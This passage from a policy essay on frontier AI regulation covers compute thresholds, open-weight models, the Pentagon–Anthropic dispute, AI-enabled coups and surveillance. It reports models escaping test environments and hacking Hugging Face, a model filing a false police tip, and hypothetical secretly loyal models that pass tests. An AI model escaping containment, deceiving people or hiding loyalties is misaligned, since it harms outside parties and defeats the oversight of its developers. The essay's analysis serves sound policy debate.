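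If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California law. A single larger model would still make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the duties to publish a model report and to report incidents apply only to models above 10^26 operations. For other models, the statute only encourages incident reports. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the public has lost little so far. A less open company could train the same models and legally publish no reports on them.

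Kaplan's figures do not refute the forecast, which covered all developers. Both problems can occur together, since a wasteful developer may train a mediocre model with 2 × 10^26 operations while a skilled one trains a much better model with 5 × 10^25. Efficiency gains make this worse every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, an ability that took 2.5 × 10^26 operations one year would take about 8 × 10^25 the next. The law would then no longer cover a new model with that ability, even though it would be just as dangerous.

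Legislators could lower the compute threshold, but the rules would then cover more models that pose little danger. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He said it was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, and warned of costs for smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). His objection is weaker if many leading models use less than 10^26 operations, as Kaplan's figures suggest. The proposed threshold would then be too low for those models by a factor of less than ten, and might be about right for some.

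The threshold also needs to be kept up to date. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let a regulator adjust the definition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

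### Other triggers

Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, because large companies already have accountants and auditors. It also protects small businesses from paperwork. But it would miss a new company with billions of dollars from investors and no product, or a thief who steals a model's weights, because neither has revenue.

A relative threshold would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect it to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35, so regulators could plan their staffing. But developers would have to know the size of their competitors' training runs, which companies often keep secret. The threshold would also rise as the largest training runs grew, so a model able to help build a weapon would eventually fall below it.

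Capability tests would apply the law to what a model can do, which is the real concern. A model that can guide a novice through making a virus is dangerous however much its training cost. But nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then it may already have escaped or been stolen. A poor result can also mean that the testers did not know how to draw out the model's full abilities, or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. And a company that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to test thoroughly.

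Perplexity is the newest suggestion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to set common limits, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The measure shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th piece of the text, its log-perplexity over *N* pieces is:

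−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Unlike a compute threshold, log-perplexity falls when a developer finds more efficient methods, so it reflects the progress Kaplan described. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics once their log-perplexity reached about 0.76. thezvi answers that everything about the models was improving at the same time, so log-perplexity and mathematical ability may only be correlated.

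In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. His published figures, as reported by IT之家, show how much this matters. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
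|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Results are also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into pieces differently. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because it uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had access to OpenAI's test data.

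Kaplan would combine several measures: capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next. A statute could similarly use a low compute threshold to decide who must test, and the test results to decide which stricter duties apply. That would keep the advance warning that compute gives without treating compute as a measure of danger. But it would cost more to run, and the regulator would need staff who could judge the tests.

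### Open-weight models and foreign developers

The laws are weakest for models that anyone can download. SB 53 and the AI Act both cover open-weight models that are large enough, so their developers have to assess the risks before publishing them. These duties are much less effective after publication. Users can cheaply remove the safety training, and SB 53 doesn't treat them as frontier developers unless they also use a vast amount of compute. An order to shut down a model works on the company's own servers but doesn't stop copies running on other people's computers.

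In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, is usually no more than six to twelve months (Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026)). The two figures measure different things, but both imply a short delay. If a law makes an American company block dangerous requests, an attacker can wait less than a year for an equally capable open model. For any given capability, the access effect means that rules on the leading developers mainly give others time to build defences.

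Proposals to regulate open-weight models meet strong opposition. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, critics conceded that it would not end open models, but feared that a regulator could later change the thresholds. thezvi replies that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse of models. This is correct for catastrophes that an open model makes possible, but legislators may reasonably decide that no current open model is that dangerous and that the benefits to research and competition are worth the risk. Any test has to happen before a model is published, because legislators cannot reverse the decision afterward.

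These laws are also hard to enforce against some foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and a firm that wants European or Californian customers has to take the local law seriously. But a laboratory abroad that posts free model weights online may have no local customers, office or bank account, so a government may have no way to collect a fine. National and state governments can then only pressure intermediaries, such as the websites that host the weights. Competition with China also makes some governments reluctant to tighten rules on their own companies.

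### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had switched off the models' safety systems. The models used a previously unknown flaw in the company's internal software to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and stayed in its systems for three days (AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*).

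OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar cases within days, according to Constantin. No Californian rule had required OpenAI to do so. State officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The statute recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

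- someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI lost control of its models, but the law did not cover the incident because nobody was killed or hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law was written to give early warning of catastrophes, and this incident was one of the clearest warnings so far.

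European law was not much more useful in July. The EU's code of practice gives companies that signed it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would have covered the Hugging Face case.

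Anthropic's later disclosures raise the question of how quickly companies notice such events. On 9 October 2026 it reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and learned where it had come from only about two months later. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

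A 15-day deadline would not necessarily have helped the police. Under SB 53, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice has not missed the deadline. A company that searches its records more carefully will also have more to report. In the deterrence model, the company partly controls *q*, its chance of being caught. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would address this if an outside auditor checked whether the monitoring worked.

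AI Central objects that audits, testing standards and incident reports would not have fixed the faulty test environment that let OpenAI's models out. That is true of incident reports, which come afterwards. But a competent auditor could examine a company's test environments before the company switches off a model's safeguards, and the Californian experts want companies to have independently verified containment procedures.

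The US government has shown that it can stop a leading model quickly without any AI safety law. Thezvi's *AI #173* reports that in June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that both models were still offline a week later. Officials cited a way around Fable's safeguards. According to thezvi, the workaround was asking the model to fix code, which revealed flaws that older models could find just as easily. The episode is strong evidence that a government can control a closed model on known servers, but poor evidence that it will choose the right model or act for the right reason.

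### The case for starting with disclosure

The best defence of the present laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an evidence dilemma much like Collingridge's, in which legislators risk acting too early or too late. SB 53 requires the companies, which have most of the expertise, to explain and document their safety practices, and gives officials some means of checking the claims. Stricter rules can then build on what officials learn. The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

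Rules for the largest developers are practical because so few companies lead the field. A dozen inspectors could know all of them, whereas a drug agency faces countless small laboratories. The leading developers sell to the public, recruit openly and depend on data centres that are impossible to hide, and their employees can now report dangers with legal protection. In these respects they resemble the nuclear power industry, which American regulators slowed for decades. Published model weights are more like the encryption program PGP, which spread so widely that no export rule could control it. Premise 6 is therefore weak for the development of new leading models but strong for abilities that open-weight models already have.

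Events since SB 53 became law partly support its defenders. Within 14 months of its signing, California had passed laws on auditors, the governor's experts had recommended binding safety standards, and OpenAI had changed its position on the act. But the law did not cover the incident that did most to bring about these changes, and the public learned of it because a company chose to disclose it. Ziosi et al. accept that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

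The first official evidence will come from the annual summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 1 January 2027. They will cover the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Newsom's November announcement mentioned dozens of recent cases in which AI models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The summaries could leave out nearly all of these cases under the current definitions.

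## When the state or the regulator is the danger

Officials can misuse AI and genetic engineering themselves, and they have soldiers, police and tax revenue to help them. A regulator can also end up serving the companies it supervises. Premise 4 leaves out both dangers because it describes the state only as an outsider that stops other people from misusing a technology. If these dangers are large enough, giving the state more power over a technology could increase the total risk of misuse.

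### How a small group could rule with AI

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. Bostrom notes that in August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet coup held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Replacing five of them with AI systems that always obey would raise the chance to about 33%.

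Human soldiers don't decide independently of one another. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Copies of one AI model would behave even more alike. They would probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it, so the outcome would depend on the model's training.

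Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn of AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. 80,000 Hours describes similar mechanisms and lists hacking separately:

- A government trains its military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. The head of state can then order the AI to seize the parliament.
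- A company executive, an official or a foreign spy secretly trains a model to serve a particular person. The model behaves normally in tests. If it helps to build later models, it can pass the loyalty on to them.
- An attacker with much better hacking tools breaks into an army's AI systems and disables them or takes them over.
- A group with far stronger AI than anyone else uses it to plan, to persuade other people to give up power, or to build a military force in secret.

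A ruler needs workers and officials. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its leaders could not have built the bomb if most of those workers had quit. With enough AI workers, a small group could run a project of that size, or a government department, without persuading anyone that the work was right.

Democratic governments have an economic reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people pay more tax. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off revolution during industrialisation. If machines did the work and the fighting, the elite would have less to fear from the public and less reason to pay for its schools, though Carvalho considers this extreme outcome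 unlikely. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, who produce little but vote in large numbers. People who lose their economic value can therefore keep their influence as long as elections still decide who governs.

People could resist this misuse of power if they saw it coming. 80,000 Hours worries that secrecy, the speed of progress and biased AI advisers would prevent them from doing so, but calls this the least studied part of the problem.

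### Safeguards against a coup, and doubts about the danger

The most direct safeguard is to train AI systems to follow the law, so that a military model would refuse an illegal order, as the Soviet unit did. This would not help if a leader changed the law first, and a model might have to judge whether an emergency decree was valid. 80,000 Hours suggests that auditors check models for secret loyalties and that developers protect the training process from tampering. To prevent exclusive access to the best systems, it suggests sharing them widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. It also proposes contracts that prevent any company or government from gaining too much influence, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

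Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence consists of forecasts and comparisons with ordinary coups. Ordinary coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but that is reassuring only as long as a coup needs many people to cooperate.

80,000 Hours lists several objections to its own case:

- Power may stay dispersed without any special effort. AI may improve too slowly for one developer to get far ahead, and existing institutions may be strong enough. Leaders might also avoid using AI for a coup because they feared that it would turn on them.
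- Concentrated power could reduce other risks. A single developer would have no competitor to race against, and fewer people could use AI to make a biological weapon.
- Life under concentrated power might be tolerable. AI could make everyone rich, and a ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture opponents.
- The forces behind concentration may be too strong to stop.
- Attempts to prevent it could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble for power.

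The first objection has the best evidence so far. Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, so access is far from exclusive, although a company that automated its own research could pull ahead. Of the other objections, 80,000 Hours takes the one about other risks most seriously, and considers it unclear whether concentrating power would reduce or increase those risks. The hope that a ruler would be kind is a weak objection, because nobody could remove one who turned out to be cruel.

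The risk that regulation backfires matters most for premise 4. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight that makes it harder for an AI company to seize power but easier for officials.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 legal dispute showed how a government may react when a supplier limits what it can do with AI. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

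On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the official record behind the government's actions "slim". Fortune (2026) reports that Lin found the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance". The statute in this case applies only to an adversary who engages in sabotage or subversion, and Lin held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith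 was not one.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other statute, by two votes to one. That law covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges also accepted the department's worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

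On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

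The government has a reasonable argument for controlling how it uses military AI. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier of critical military AI should not keep control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company. A supplier that can train restrictions into military AI could also train in a secret loyalty, although Anthropic announced its restrictions publicly.

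This argument justifies ending the contract, but it does not explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should be unable to use Claude for its payroll. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials who served under presidents of both parties warn that the appeals ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". They also expect the ruling to discourage developers from building safeguards.

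None of this proves that the department planned to spy on Americans. But a promise to stay within the law does not rule out surveillance that the law allows, and American agencies have legally bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. If Congress banned the two disputed uses, the limits would not depend on a company's terms or on a minister's willingness to tolerate them.

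### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

The state would need far more power to contain misuse completely. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, secrecy, confiscation and the threat of punishment would all fail. The remaining option is preventive policing, in which the state watches everyone closely enough to intercept attackers while they are still preparing.

As an extreme example, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors check the officers for abuse.

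Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks technology may soon bring the price down to $140, but he did not estimate that figure from an existing system. He adds that such a system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

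Reliability is a harder problem than cost. If each of the roughly 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual tried to destroy a city, a system that stopped 99.9% of them would still lose eight cities. If each of them could release a germ that ended civilisation, even a 99.99% success rate would leave a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. To get that chance below 1%, the system could miss no more than one attacker in 800,000.

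A system this sensitive would also catch innocent people. Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

He also argues that governments may have to build the surveillance network before they need it, because a reliable one would take years, while a blogger could turn a laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within a week. A government could build the network and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom acknowledges that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler only has to switch it on. He proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent bodies would have to approve each use, and officials would see only the information they needed, with names and faces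 removed where possible. He suggests that building the system carefully in calm times might even reduce the risk of despotism, if it would otherwise be built carelessly in a panic.

Bostrom does not conclude that the world should build the Panopticon. He says his paper leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and that a full judgement would have to include them. He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

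### Huemer's case for tyranny

The philosopher Michael Huemer reaches a similar position from a libertarian starting point. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, calls the argument one of the few against liberty that he finds hard to answer. By "tyranny" he means a very intrusive state, and he excludes concentration camps and bans on criticising the government. The argument runs roughly as follows:

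1. Human extinction would be an enormous loss. If eight billion people at a time lived for 80 years each over the next million years, there would be 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction therefore has an expected cost of 100 million lives.
2. Technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can turn nearly all of it to harmful ends.
3. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everyone.
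4. People are so varied that at least one in eight billion would do it.
5. Controls on particular technologies will fail, because nobody can predict every dangerous one. Defences will fail for the same reason, and because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them.
6. The only remaining solution he can find is to monitor everyone all the time, especially government officials.

Huemer ends by asking readers for a better alternative.

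The third step is the weakest. Tools may keep getting more powerful without any becoming powerful enough for one person to kill everyone, and defensive tools improve as well. Huemer illustrates the advantage of attack with nuclear missiles, which are cheaper to build than to shoot down. Attack may not have this advantage with other threats. Good air filters, for instance, protect a building against many germs at once.

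The first step can also be used against the conclusion. Suppose worldwide surveillance raised the chance of a permanent and terrible dictatorship by one in a million. If life under it were as bad as no life at all, the expected loss would again be 100 million lives. Huemer observes that until now only governments have been able to kill more than a few thousand people at once. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. When a reader objected that the state is an existential risk too, Huemer agreed, but replied that this doesn't help against dangerous individuals.

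Another reader suggested holding sellers of dangerous products liable for how customers use them, so that sellers would investigate buyers thoroughly. This resembles DNA synthesis screening and would need much less surveillance. But like other controls on particular products, it works only if an attacker has to buy something recognisable.

### When surveillance makes the danger worse

A surveillance state could fail by becoming despotic or, as Ćirković fears, by radicalising some of the people it watches.

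The effect of radicalisation depends on how well the surveillance works. If the police stop a share *s* of attacks, and resentment multiplies the number of attackers by *g*, surveillance reduces the number of successful attacks only when:

*g* × (1 − *s*) < 1

If the police stop 90% of attacks, the number of attackers would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit. If they stop only 20%, growth of 25% would be enough. Radicalisation is therefore a good argument against heavy-handed policing that stops few attacks, but a poor one against the nearly perfect system Bostrom imagines.

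Despotism is a greater danger with the nearly perfect system, because a more effective system is harder to resist. Police who can detect anyone preparing a biological weapon can also detect anyone organising a strike. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that people who feel constantly watched may stop saying anything unpopular. If a world government ran it, people could not flee to a freer country, and no rival state could show that another system works better.

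Ćirković would prefer to predict dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that governments could steer research away from the worst branches. He compares this to a mechanic who knows which parts of a car tend to fail and doesn't have to monitor all of them. Such a map would be much less intrusive than the Panopticon. But it would show attackers which branches to explore, and it would miss whatever its makers failed to imagine.

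### Regulatory capture

Even a government that doesn't want to oppress anyone may regulate badly. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry typically acquires regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture.

Stigler's explanation is that a few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses very little. Suppose a rule transfers $1 billion a year from 330 million Americans to five companies. Each company gains $200 million, enough to justify an expensive lobbying campaign, but each American loses about $3, too little to justify spending an afternoon reading about the rule. Politicians, who need money and votes, therefore hear mostly from the companies.

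One of the most valuable favours a regulator can do for an industry is to make a rule that keeps out competitors. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let any new major carrier start since the board's creation in 1938. A safety rule can have the same effect if small companies cannot afford to comply with it.

Regulatory capture is not inevitable. Congress opened the airline market to competition in 1978, although most of the big airlines opposed this, and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated the airlines. But AI companies have an advantage beyond money, because regulators need the companies' engineers to explain what the models can do.

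Carvalho describes an even closer relationship, in which governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use this advantage to buy businesses in other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because their systems matter for national security, the state eventually makes them partners. They could then punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI. Officials in this scenario cannot regulate the companies independently, because the companies' success is also the government's.

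### AI lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have quickly become more active in politics. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $20 million in 2024, but that covered all its political interests, not just AI.

Much larger sums went into the campaigns before the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own groups to influence state elections.

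These sums show that the companies consider the rules important, but they don't prove capture. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and AI money went to both sides. Changes to laws are better evidence. New York reduced the fines in the RAISE Act after industry lobbying, and California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53.

The industry has also lost important fights. Congress rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and OpenAI failed to stop SB 53. So far the companies seem able to weaken rules but not prevent them.

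A strict rule that a company supports may be meant to improve safety or to keep out smaller rivals. The rule's details are better evidence of its purpose than the company's support. A fee that rises with revenue and an exemption for low-risk models suggest that the purpose is safety, whereas a fixed fee of $50 million would mostly protect established companies.

### The conflict between limiting access and spreading control

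Premises 1 to 3 imply that fewer people should have dangerous capabilities, but a rule that limits a capability to a few people also concentrates control over it. How serious this conflict is depends on what those people can do with that control.

Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored providers make DNA for everyone, instead of letting people buy their own synthesis machines. If a country licensed ten providers, a regulator could keep an inspector at each, which would be impractical with thousands of laboratories that own machines. Scientists could no longer make DNA unobserved, but they could still order it for almost any purpose, so most of their research would be unaffected.

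The ten providers would gain some power, because they could raise prices, lobby against new licences and see what every laboratory was working on. A hostile government could use them to cut off scientists it disliked, or to supply a secret weapons programme like the one the Soviet Union hid behind a civilian medical company. But controlling a country's supply of DNA would not be enough to run the country. A few big companies already make most of the world's synthetic DNA, so the market would become only modestly more concentrated.

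Licences for AI developers involve the same trade-off with much higher stakes:

| | A few licensed DNA providers | A few licensed AGI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What customers can still do | Order nearly any harmless sequence | Use the models on the developer's terms |
| What the providers gain | Higher prices and knowledge of research plans | Skilled labour for almost any purpose, including politics and war |
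| What a government gains by controlling them | Power over biologists | Possibly the means to rule without the public's cooperation |
| Why the limit might fail | Foreign suppliers and existing machines | Foreign models and weights that people have already downloaded |

Suppose only three companies may develop AGI, and one official decides who keeps a licence. The official could threaten to revoke the licence of any company that refused to help with surveillance. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned government purchasing, so the company could still sell to private customers who were not defence contractors, but a company that lost its licence would have no legal business left. The three companies might also support politicians who promised never to license another competitor.

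Issuing more licences would make it harder for one company or official to dominate, but it would also give thieves more places to steal a model from. If each developer had a 2% chance per year of having its model stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft would be about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten. The best number of licences therefore depends on security. If the government required better protection and this cut each developer's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one theft among ten developers would be about 5%.

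A government can also divide control without giving more people the capability. One agency could issue licences, a court could review any decision to withdraw one, and a legislative committee could inspect how the government itself uses AI. For the most dangerous uses, several bodies could each have to give permission, as in Bostrom's structured transparency. If three independent bodies would each wrongly approve an abusive request 10% of the time, all three would approve it only 0.1% of the time. Requiring all three approvals would also slow decisions and block more proper requests. If each body approved 95% of proper requests, only 86% would get through all three.

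These figures hold only if the bodies are independent. If the president can dismiss the members of all three, the second and third approvals add little protection. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, since the American president can legally order a first strike without anyone else's approval.

Courts provide a check that officials cannot easily dismiss, but they are slow. Judge Lin ruled six months after the government's first announcement, and the company still faces the other designation. That delay is tolerable in a contract dispute but would be too long in a coup. Courts should therefore be able to suspend a government order immediately, before they decide the whole case.

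Audits of government AI use could find problems earlier. Military and police AI systems could keep records that officials cannot alter, and inspectors with security clearances could check those records for illegal orders or warrantless surveillance. The same audit for secret loyalties can reveal a model that serves a company executive, a general or a foreign government. California's and New York's frontier AI laws require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but do not require the government to explain how it uses the models it buys.

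## What can be added to national regulation

People who think national regulation will not suffice have proposed four main additions. An agreement between states addresses premise 5, since national rules fail partly because they stop at the border and because governments weaken them for fear of their rivals. Differential technology development addresses premises 1 and 2 by changing which capabilities arrive first. Adaptation is meant for a world in which many actors have a dangerous capability, and it addresses premise 3 by reducing the harm they can do with it. Moral enhancement also addresses premise 3, by changing what people want to do.

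### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to regulate a technology strictly. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| The state's choice | Rival regulates | Rival deregulates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 6 | 1 |
| Deregulate, with no harm to itself | 7 | 4 |
| Deregulate, with a harm of 2 to itself | 5 | 2 |

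If unsafe technology does no harm to the state that builds it, only the first two rows matter. The state then gains by deregulating, whether or not its rival regulates. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival regulates, and 4 instead of 1 if the rival doesn't. Both states therefore deregulate and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both regulated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to regulate doesn't help, because each state would break its promise even if it were sure that the other would keep its word.

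Now suppose that unsafe technology also lowers its builder's payoff by 2, for example because a state's own AI models attack its hospitals. The first and third rows then apply. A state does better to regulate if its rival regulates (6 against 5) and to deregulate if its rival deregulates (2 against 1). Mutual restraint is stable once each state trusts the other, but a race that leaves both with 2 is also stable.

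How much trust restraint requires depends on the harm. If *h* is the harm to the builder and *p* is the chance that the rival regulates, the state does better by regulating when:

*p* > (3 − *h*)/2

If *h* is 2, the state should regulate only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to regulate too. If *h* is 2.5, a 25% chance is enough. Below 1, the state should not regulate even if it is certain that its rival will, and above 3 it should regulate whatever it expects its rival to do.

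But *h* includes only the harm that a state adds by its own decision. If the rival is about to release an equally dangerous system that would reach everyone, deregulating may add almost nothing to the danger. Suppose the harm of 2 applies only when the rival regulates. The state then needs to be 75% sure that its rival will regulate, instead of 50%, before regulating is worthwhile. Even if the harm were 10, it would still need to be 25% sure. A danger to all humanity therefore makes restraint more attractive, but doesn't guarantee it.

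### Do states misread the game?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments see AI as a more competitive contest than it really is. Abiri's name for the resulting policy is the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a state gives up safety oversight to win the AI race and plans to restore it after winning. This makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

- A state that gets ahead can stay ahead.
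- Safety rules slow developers enough to affect the race.
- The security gained by being first outweighs the danger from poorly regulated AI.

Abiri answers the first claim with a public ranking of chatbots, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity, and American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri answers the second claim with research finding that well-designed rules often encourage innovation, though much of that research is about environmental regulation. On the third claim, Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI more likely, and that these would hurt the state that deregulates as well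 as others.

In the game, the first two points mean that deregulating gains less than governments think, and the third means that *h* is larger. Abiri suggests several reasons for the mistake. AI companies benefit from light rules and encourage the fear of China. People also tend to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which is called "zero-sum bias". And when one state tries to make itself safer, it alarms the other, which responds in kind. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Abiri finds a milder version of the same policy in China, which dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

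The first assumption is well supported for the leads that countries have had so far. The evidence is less convincing for AGI, because a system that could speed up AI research might turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one. Abiri answers this mainly with examples of earlier treaties, but a technology like nerve gas could not speed up its own development. The speed at which AI spreads also gives a state only limited reason to regulate alone. If a rival's unsafe model reaches everyone within months, a state's own rules will do little to protect it, so it needs the rival to regulate as well.

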